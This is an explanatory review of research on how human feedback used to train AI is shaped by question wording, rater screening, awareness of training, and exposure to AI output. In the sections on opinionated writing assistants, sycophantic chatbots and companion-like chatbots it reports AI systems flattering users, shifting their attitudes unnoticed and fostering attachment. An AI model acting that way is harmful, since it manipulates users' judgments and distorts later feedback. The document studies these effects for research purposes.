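The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* met this condition by giving everyone the same goal. Participants learned a driving game on a grid. An ordinary move subtracted one point, a coin added one, reaching the destination added 50, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. These values are the game's reward function, the rule that assigns a score to each move. The researchers excluded participants who failed a test of whether they understood it. The remaining participants compared pairs of short drives, usually three moves long, and chose one from each pair. An algorithm then estimated the point values from these choices alone.

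It can do so only by assuming a rule that connects points to choices. Under the most common assumption, people compare partial returns:

partial return = the sum of the points earned during the drive.

Another possibility is that people compare regret, which measures how much a drive falls short of the best possible play:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

Here V is the highest total a player could still earn from a given position. This formula applies when moves have predictable results.

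The two rules can lead to different choices between collecting coins and heading for the goal. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal and each coin can be collected once. Drive A collects two coins in three moves but ends nine moves from the goal. Drive B makes three moves straight towards the goal and ends three moves away.

- A earns −3 + 2 = −1 during the drive, and B earns −3. Partial return favours A.
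- The best possible total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. After A, a player can finish with at most −1 + 41 = 40, so A has a regret of 4. After B, the best total is −3 + 47 = 44, so its regret is 0. Regret favours B.

Given these gaps, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that someone who compares partial returns will choose A about 88% of the time and someone who compares regrets will choose it about 2% of the time, even if they agree completely about what coins, moves and the goal are worth. If a person chooses B because it is better driving, an algorithm that assumes partial return will treat the choice as evidence that empty road is worth more than coins.

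Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence which rule people used. In one experiment, they displayed either the partial return or the regret of each drive, without telling participants to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two numbers, gave them practice choices and corrected their mistakes. In a third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

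The table shows how often choices matched each rule in the control group and in the group the researchers were steering towards that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training people, then testing them in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
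| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In their main tests, the researchers checked whether the target rule predicted a group's choices better than it predicted the control group's. Showing people the numbers had a significant effect for both rules (p < 0.01), as did training people and testing them in the same game. In the new game, training had a significant effect only for partial return (p < 0.01). Rewording the question also had a significant effect only for partial return (p < 0.05).

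The new game replaced the vehicle with a spaceship and gave its moves and objects different point values. The choices of people who had learned to calculate regret no longer followed regret more closely than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect mental fatigue. On seven-point scales, these participants found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and felt less able to calculate the measure they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0). There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already chose the lower-regret option 73% of the time.

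A further experiment showed how difficult it is to predict the effect of a question. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so that a good decision could end badly. They compared regret, which judges only the decisions, with a third rule, change in expected return, which also counts luck:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start).

The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to lead people to follow the third rule. With ten people per group, choices barely moved towards that rule but moved significantly towards the regret rule.

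The evidence is strongest for displaying the numbers, since that experiment had the most participants and found large differences for both rules. The training experiment also changed the question people answered. Those trained in partial return, for example, were asked "which path has the highest score so far?", which could account for some of the effect. The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although the choices in most experiments came from only nine or ten people per group. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The results therefore apply to people who understood the task well and are weaker evidence of how a typical rater would respond.

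### When shaping the answers helps

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as potentially useful rather than as contamination. An algorithm has to assume some rule connecting people's goals to their choices, and it will misread people who follow a different one. Researchers can look for a rule that describes people better, or they can help people follow the rule the algorithm already uses. The second approach, if it succeeds, changes people's answers without changing their goals, so the algorithm should infer those goals more accurately.

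The researchers tested this by learning a reward function from each group's choices. They had a program drive as well as possible according to that function, and scored its driving with the real points. They called a result near-optimal if its score closed at least 90% of the gap between random driving and the best possible driving. For almost every amount of data, choices made with the numbers shown led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's choices. Rewording the question helped for both rules in the original game. Training in regret helped even in the new game, where it had not made people's choices fit the rule any better.

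Training in partial return was the exception. In the original game it made people's choices fit the algorithm's assumption much better, yet the program learned to drive poorly, probably because comparisons between drives of equal length don't show whether an ordinary move gains or loses points. If every move earned two more points, the three-move drives A and B would earn 5 and 3 instead of −1 and −3. The gap would still be 2, so the predicted choices would be the same. But an ordinary move would then gain a point instead of losing one, and a program could score higher by driving in circles forever than by reaching the goal.

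Only a comparison between drives of different lengths can reveal the error, because the extra points no longer cancel out. The results improved when the researchers added 50 such comparisons, with answers calculated from the rule. Without them, an algorithm that assumed partial return had learned better driving from people trained in regret, even though their choices did not follow its assumption. Choices that match the algorithm's assumption more closely therefore do not guarantee that it will learn the right goal.

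Shaping answers makes the most sense when the goal is settled in advance and people only need to report on it consistently. A company that wants to know which of two summaries contains fewer errors should ask exactly that. If it asks which is more "helpful", one rater may choose the more informative summary, another the more supportive one, and a third the one easiest to act on, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. A more precise question reduces this confusion without requiring anyone to change their values.

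Training is riskier when it tells people which considerations should count. Participants trained in partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the better path was always the one with the higher score so far. Those trained in regret averaged 6.3 for the corresponding rule. Control groups' choices in both the original game and the new game also fitted regret better than partial return. The training had taught people to give answers they only partly agreed with, but those answers entered the dataset as ordinary preferences.

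In the driving game, researchers could compare the learned reward with the real points, but a chatbot developer usually has no true score to check against. If new instructions make raters agree more often, the developer may have clarified the question or merely taught everyone to apply the same questionable standard. The reward model would fit the new labels better in both cases. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier research that found this kind of instruction bias can make a model's performance look better than it is.

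The experiments' percentages do not carry over directly to chatbots, because most feedback training for language models treats a reply as a single step, which removes most of the difference between partial return and regret. The difference could matter more for AI agents that work through long tasks. A rater who watches a coding agent for ten minutes might reward it for the number of tests it has passed so far, or for how well it has set up the program to be finished. An interface that shows a running count of passed tests would encourage the rater to reward the count.

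Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of preferences, each with a different question, and learning from all of them. In their example of a lottery, people who judge outcomes will say that winning is better than losing, while people who judge decisions may say that buying a ticket was a mistake. Both answers are informative, provided the developer records which question people were answering.

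## How people answer when they know they are training a system

In the driving game, the researchers changed people's answers by changing the screen, the question or the practice. People can also change their answers on their own once they know a system will learn from them. Someone who presses thumbs up may then be rating the current reply, trying to influence later ones, or both.

### Turning down money to teach fairness

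Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game to test whether people answer differently when they know they are training an AI. In the game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Participants played as responders, against proposers described as other people or as AI. Some were told that their choices would train an AI proposer, while the others were told nothing about training. Those who knew they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when they could not benefit from the AI they were training.

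*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports two experiments that show how this worked. Each participant received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. In every round, trainers saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their response. In the first experiment, 110 trainers expected to face the AI themselves in a later session with higher stakes. They rejected more unfair offers than the 103 people in the control group did (p = 0.01), but no more of the fair ones.

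Those trainers may only have wanted better offers for themselves later. To test this, the second experiment added 107 people who trained the AI knowing that only other participants would face it. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who were training it for their own later session, and both groups did so more often than the control group (p < 0.001). Judging from the test statistics, trainers and controls differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. In the second experiment, trainers also rejected more offers of $4, which the researchers classed as fair.

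Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink if people had to give up much more money to teach an AI.

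Even a small change in how often people reject offers could alter what a system learns. Suppose developers train an AI proposer to keep as much of the $10 as possible, and it can offer either $3 or $5. If people accept $3 70% of the time and $5 95% of the time, the AI keeps an average of $4.90 by offering $3 and $4.75 by offering $5, so training favours the low offer. If people who know they are training the AI accept $3 only 60% of the time, the low offer earns it an average of $4.20, and training favours the even split.

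If the trainers would otherwise have been content with $3, this is a report change. Whether it harms training depends on what the AI is for. It would make a system meant to predict everyday bargaining less accurate. For a system meant to make offers that people consider fair, the extra rejections are useful because they reveal a wish that people might not pay to express in an ordinary game.

In GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, Treiman gives an example of the harm. People who know they are training a self-driving car may drive unusually carefully, but a car that learns from them could be dangerous in a city where other drivers expect it to run a short yellow light. Trainers can also have bad intentions. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and antisemitic posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

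### Why the behaviour lasted

Participants in the 2024 study came back two or three days later to play again, and this time the researchers told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues conclude that a few minutes of training had created a habit.

This cannot be an attempt to teach the AI, because people were no longer training one. They may have repeated their earlier choices out of habit or to be consistent, without changing their view of a $3 offer. Or training may have changed their judgment, making such offers seem more unfair. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer cannot assume that people will go back to their old behaviour as soon as data collection ends.

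It is also unclear why participants changed their behavior in the first place. The effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam picture, which may have made trainers feel watched. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested that participants might not have been thinking about the consequences for the AI, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

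*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three further experiments, in which participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make later. Someone training it for their own benefit should have accepted low offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers from them in future. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as evidence that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. The rejections are evidence against calculated self-interest, but participants could also have decided, after careful thought, to give up money to make the AI fairer.

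### Who reads the notice

The reminders in these experiments were hard to miss, but most chatbot users learn that the chatbot trains on their data only through a consent notice, if at all. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let participants choose whether their play would train an AI and whether to read how it would use their data. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, detailed and brief notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

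Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only if they engage with the information. However, participants chose whether to read it. People who care more about fairness may be more likely to read such notices and might have rejected more offers anyway, which could explain part of the gap between readers and non-readers. A developer who got more people to read the notice could not predict from this study how much of the gap would remain.

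Consent also affects who is in the data. Some interviewees in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a real choice. One knew that language models were learning from her work but could not stop it. If developers let such people leave, the mix of people in the data would change. Whether that harmed training would depend on how much those who left differed from those who stayed, which we can't learn from these interviews.

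### Steering a recommender

Participants in the ultimatum game had to guess how the AI would learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people's beliefs about a learning algorithm change. They looked at recommenders, systems that use people's past behaviour to choose songs, videos or products for them.

They distinguish between naive and strategic users. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way is most rewarding at that moment. A strategic user also considers what the response will do to later recommendations, and so tries to maximize the expected value of

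U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T).

Here Z₁ is the first item recommended, B₁ is the user's response, U is how much the user gets out of it, and T is the number of recommendations. A strategic user's behavior depends on how they believe the algorithm works, even if they are wrong. If T is 1, there are no later recommendations to influence, so the two users behave alike.

Suppose a user would get 3 points of enjoyment from watching a cat video. They believe that if they watch it, the next ten recommendations will all be cat videos, worth 1 point each. That makes 13 points. If they skip it, they expect ten varied videos worth 2 points each, or 20 points. A strategic user therefore skips a video they would have enjoyed, and the recommender records a lack of interest.

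In the model, strategic users change their behaviour if their beliefs about the algorithm change, or if they expect to receive more recommendations later. Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with a music player they built, using data from 657 people. About half expected personal recommendations at the end of the study. The others believed the study was about what people in general like. After a five-minute warm-up, one group was told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and a third received no new information. All three groups then listened for another five minutes. The player chose every song at random, so differences between the groups could not come from better or worse recommendations.

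Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most pressed those buttons for an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. Those given no new information were in between. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some of the pleasure of listening to give the algorithm more information.

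Cen and colleagues think that participants' trying to do what the researchers wanted does not fully explain their behavior. People who read the instructions about listening time pressed the like and dislike buttons less, although those instructions did not mention likes. People who expected recommendations also used controls such as pause more, although no instructions had mentioned those controls. The second finding is more convincing, because telling people to think about listening time may distract them from the like and dislike buttons.

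One result fits the model less well. If people were adapting to get better recommendations, what they learned about the algorithm should have affected those who expected recommendations more than those who didn't, but the researchers found no significant difference. Participants may have been following habits from services such as Spotify, even when they had nothing to gain. Or they may have been willing to help an algorithm learn about other people's tastes, much as some players in the ultimatum game trained an AI for strangers.

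Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to a recommender or hide things from it. About 47% described clearly adapting their behaviour, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough because the question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it, and because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47% figure. The individual answers are more informative. One person gave a thumbs up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar ones, used private browsing, or kept several accounts.

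These are changes in what people report. A listener who gives a thumbs up to a song they hate, in order to get more punk music, misstates their opinion of the song but accurately requests the genre. The rating improves recommendations if the system uses it to choose a genre, but worsens them if the system uses it to find similar songs. It can also mislead a company comparing two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might receive more likes because its recommendations are worse and users are working harder to correct them.

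Chatbot users have less reason than recommender users to try to teach the system for their own benefit. A music recommender can respond to one listener's clicks within a few songs, but a single thumbs up may make no noticeable difference to the replies that user gets from a chatbot. Results from the ultimatum game suggest that some people would still try to teach the system for the sake of others, at least when they can see a reminder and give up little by doing so.

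### Why feedback is not a fixed reward

People who deliberately train a system also take account of how well it has been doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing some green squares. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous reward).

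The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, another saw an alright dog that avoided them by an unnecessarily long route, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the long safe route. Its first step was identical for all three groups, and the researchers compared the feedback each group gave on that step.

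| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had performed badly before, and to punish it otherwise. They all had the same goal, so the change was in what they reported. They appear to have been commenting on the dog's progress.

A fixed reward function has to give the same step the same value every time, and so cannot represent this feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

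advantage = expected total reward after taking this action − expected total reward from behaving as usual.

Suppose a dog can choose between three actions that lead to total rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If it always chooses the worst, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once it always chooses the best, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves a scolding. The best action's own advantage has then fallen to 3 − 3 = 0, so the trainer can stop praising it.

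An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward can fail when trainers change their feedback as the learner progresses. When the praise stops, it may lower its estimate of the best action's value and unlearn that action. If trainers praise a recovery more than they punish the mistake before it, an algorithm that maximizes total praise can gain by repeating the mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, that instead uses feedback directly to make recent actions more or less likely, and they used it to teach a robot five behaviours. Such changes in feedback help this kind of algorithm because they show which way to improve.

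The results do not fit the advantage formula exactly. The alright dog had already taken the long route twice, so taking it again was its usual behaviour and had an advantage of zero. Participants still gave it clearly negative feedback, perhaps because they were frustrated that it had not improved. They also did not punish the good dog's decline more than the alright dog's lack of progress. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against treating feedback as a fixed reward than it is for the advantage formula.

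The same problem could affect hearts on chatbot replies. A user might heart a mildly encouraging reply in January, when most replies are curt, and ignore the same reply in June, when most are warmer. If the developer combines both months of data, the user will seem undecided about that reply. Asking people to choose between two replies removes some of this effect, because higher expectations that lower both scores equally do not change the choice. But raters can still use comparisons to steer the model. A rater who thinks it has become too wordy might choose the shorter reply even when the longer one is slightly better.

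### When developers grade the raters

Paid raters know that they are training a system because it is their job, and developers often assess their work. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, is a well-documented early example. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recounts that the researchers compared applicants' answers with their own and generally rejected people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also graded applicants' sample replies to sensitive prompts. After hiring, they wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They were open about the purpose, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences".

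Screening raters by how often they agree with the designers changes who gives the feedback. Suppose half of the applicants agree with the designers on 85% of comparisons and the other half on 65%. Each applicant judges 20 comparisons and must match the designers on at least 15 to be hired. About 93% of the first group will pass, but only about 25% of the second. People with the second group's tastes will then make up only about a fifth of those hired. The remaining raters will also tend to agree with one another, which the developer might mistake for evidence that the questions have clear answers.

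Screening also gives raters a reason to change what they report. When raters disagree with the designers, those whose income depends on matching them do better by predicting the designers' choice than by giving their own. Feedback on mistakes and answers in the chat room make the prediction easier. Some raters may come to share the designers' standards, which would be a change in judgment, while others may only learn to reproduce them. InstructGPT's procedure created these incentives, but we can't tell from its description how strongly raters responded. Fatigue could also alter their answers.

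Not all developers screened raters in this way. In research published in 2022, Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them by agreement. It still selected raters, but mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not directly for sharing the designers' opinions. It also discussed difficult cases with them in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks may have made their judgments less independent.

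Whether any of this harms training depends on whose judgment the developer wants to collect. Coyne separates three possible roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or represent the public, with some authority to decide how a system should behave. Selecting and training raters to agree with the designers makes sense for the first role. It works against the other two because it removes or discourages disagreement the developer needs to hear. A company that screens for agreement and then presents the result as the public's preference also attributes its own choices to the public.

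Coyne recommends deciding which role raters should have for each quality they judge, and wording the question to match. For example, raters who are asked "Which best fits company policy?" are answering honestly when they predict what the designers want. InstructGPT's instructions asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without specifying by whose standard, so raters had to guess whether to give their own opinion, the public's or their employer's.

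## Whether exposure to AI output changes people's judgments

People can also change just by reading what an AI writes, without training it. In the ultimatum game, people who had trained an AI kept rejecting low offers days later, but that habit came from the training, since they had seen nothing from the AI that they could have learned it from. Someone who reads a chatbot's replies every day may adopt the opinions in them, come to see them as examples of a good answer, or do neither.

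A change in someone's idea of a good answer directly affects their later feedback on all topics, whereas a changed opinion mainly affects feedback on the topic it concerns. Someone who comes to oppose the death penalty after discussing it with a chatbot may rate replies about the death penalty differently, but will probably rate a recipe as they did before. If months of long, warm replies instead lead them to find short ones rude, their feedback on recipes and tax advice will change too. Most experiments have measured changed opinions rather than changed standards for rating answers.

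### Writing assistants that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both their posts, which 500 other people assessed, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

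*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this work with two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete system. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and the average shift was about half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

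dig.watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also influenced people more than pre-written arguments did. If participants had only been learning from the content of the arguments, reading them should have worked about as well. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation: suggestions arrive while people are deciding what to say, and people then work the AI's framing into their own experiences and reasoning. However, its evidence is "not strictly causal".

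Learning is hard to separate from distortion here, because changing one's mind after meeting a good argument is reasonable. But in the social media experiment, the researchers could set the assistant to argue for either side, so the direction in which people's views moved depended on that setting. Both studies measured attitudes after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasted.

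### Flattering chatbots

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophancy affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

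The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, with friendly or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, with reply labelled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
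| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophancy also increased trust in the adviser. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants in the sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the critical one.

People trusted a reply less and rated it lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict about as much either way. A reply that gets a low rating may therefore still have influenced the reader.

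In the imagined disputes, flattery pushed people away from the Reddit users' verdict. The results for the real disputes are harder to interpret, because no outsider had judged who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues deliberately prompted people to recall ambiguous conflicts, according to their 2025 preprint of the study. Some participants may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot may have persuaded them that they were wrong. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism.

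The quality ratings show that flattery immediately gets better feedback, but not that it changes how people rate answers, because the two groups rated different replies. To test for that change, the researchers would have had to ask both groups to rate the same further reply. They also measured every outcome after a single interaction.

If flattered users then supply training labels, the next model may learn from judgments that the last one distorted. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), by Glickman and Sharot, is about such loops. Cheng and colleagues cite it for the finding that AI can entrench people's biases, especially because people don't realize how much it can influence them. Such a bias would mainly affect feedback on answers it is relevant to. For example, a rater who has become too quick to see anger in faces might mislabel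 descriptions of photographs but not computer code.

### A month with a companion-like chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the model's internal activations. The most companion-like version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least companion-like was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version and to either emotional or political topics.

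After the first conversation, people rated the companion-like chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the companion-like chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

This comes close to a randomized test of whether exposure changes rating standards, because the models stayed the same while the ratings changed. But each participant rated only their own chatbot, after a different conversation each day. A user may tire of a joke repeated through the week but still like warm replies as much as ever. To know whether participants had also started to judge other chatbots differently, we would need them all to rate the same set of replies.

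Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, build a mathematical model that assumes people's preferences drift towards whatever a system produces. The trial fits this assumption for the colder chatbots, which people came to like more, but not for the companion-like ones.

Participants grew more attached to the companion-like versions even as they enjoyed them less. They were on average 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. By the end, they also expressed a 5.8-point stronger wish for future AI companionship. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Benefits to their health don't seem to explain this, since Kirk and colleagues found no effect of companion-like behaviour on emotional or social health.

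In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had just one conversation. A month later, the companion-like versions had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship (1.3 points, p = 0.51). The effects of one flattering chat or one session with a biased writing assistant may fade in the same way, but this trial didn't test either. How long the change lasts after a month of exposure is also unclear, since the researchers measured it at the end of that month.

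### Choosing an AI again

People may also want to talk to an AI again because they have learned what it is like. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 944 people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either a chatbot or another participant. They first said which they would prefer, but were assigned to one regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The assignment made a difference even among people who had originally asked for a human.

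Much of this looks like learning, since people found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, while those who had asked for a human and got one found that person less supportive than expected. But the human was a stranger with no training, so participants learned little about how an AI compares with a friend or a therapist.

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study, carried out with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants said before and after the study whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with.

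| Assigned topics | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% overall. The shift depended on the topic, so mere familiarity with ChatGPT probably doesn't explain it. However, participants only reported whom they would choose in the future, and the study did not track whom they actually turned to.

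If people do act on these changed preferences, the composition of the feedback data will change even if nobody's rating standard does. More users will bring personal problems to chatbots, and more of the hearts and thumbs will come from people who want comfort.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The most direct evidence on rating standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

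For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

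A simple model shows how verdicts can become harsher while the ranking stays the same. Let q(a) and q(b) be the quality a voter sees in two answers, and r the lowest quality they will accept. The voter says that both are bad if

max(q(a), q(b)) < r.

If the answers are worth 6 and 4 to the voter and r is 5, the first answer wins. If r rises to 7, the same answers get a "both are bad" vote, although the voter still thinks the first is better. The voter can also come to value the answers less by reading more carefully and noticing more mistakes. That would be learning, but the votes would look the same as if the voter had become more demanding.

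Chen and colleagues checked whether something other than the voters had changed. The rise remained when they compared prompts of similar difficulty and language, looked only at easy English prompts, or compared votes cast within periods between website changes. The log does not contain the prompts, so these checks rely on labels such as "problem solving". People may have learned to ask harder questions in ways the labels don't capture.

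New users could also have been pickier than old ones, so the researchers followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. These voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The figure was 2.30 when the researchers compared votes by the same voter on the same pair at least a month apart, though this comparison used only 11,642 votes. They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people in one office or household. Each month's newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to say "both are bad" in their first vote on the same pair. They may have acquired higher standards elsewhere, or been a different kind of person from earlier arrivals.

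This is strong evidence that people's use of the "both are bad" button changed, but weaker evidence that AI output caused the change. The researchers did not know which other chatbots voters had used. The average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so they could not separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as people's reliance on AI at work. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that any effect of exposure builds up slowly.

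Rising standards distort pooled heart and thumb ratings more than they distort choices between two answers. However, the stable ranking on Chatbot Arena does not show that people's tastes stayed the same. For example, voters could have come to prefer warmer replies while the stronger model in each pair still won about as often.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question, in which researchers would give people access to stronger or weaker AI, ask everyone to rate the same saved pairs of answers, and repeat the ratings after a delay. Without it, the direct evidence is largely the Arena votes, which record a change in standards but not its cause, and the companion trial, which randomized exposure but never had participants rate the same replies.

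### What people say about their own preferences

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that people reported little change in how they wanted AI to behave. The researchers went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had written a few sentences about this in 2023. About 22 months later, they showed participants their own words and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. Although the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the words still did.

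People easily agree with statements, especially their own. Participants in Wu's experiment missed most of the swaps when someone secretly reversed their choices, so people may also endorse an old statement that no longer quite fits their views. The statements were also broad enough that someone who wrote in 2023 that AI should be "clear and friendly" could still agree with every word after coming to expect much friendlier replies.

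What people say they want from AI might be a poor guide to their feedback, even if it never changes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people's written wishes for AI help predict which of two answers they will rank higher. Adding a measure of similarity to those wishes improved accuracy by 0.06 percentage points over a prediction from everyone's pooled preferences, and the true improvement could be zero. A better measure might show a stronger link, but this result gives little reason to expect stable ratings from people whose stated wishes are stable.

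The survey is also weak evidence of change. When invited to edit their statement, 46.8% of participants did so. The edits averaged 121 characters, about one sentence, and may have clarified an old preference or added a new one. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%. People may have wanted this more after using chatbots, or may only have learned that it was possible. The survey had no comparison group that had avoided AI for two years, so any real change could have had other causes.

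The original study kept the answers that participants rated in 2023. Asking the same people to rate some of those answers again, without showing them their earlier scores, would have been a much more direct test of whether their standards had changed than asking whether they still agreed with their earlier judgments.

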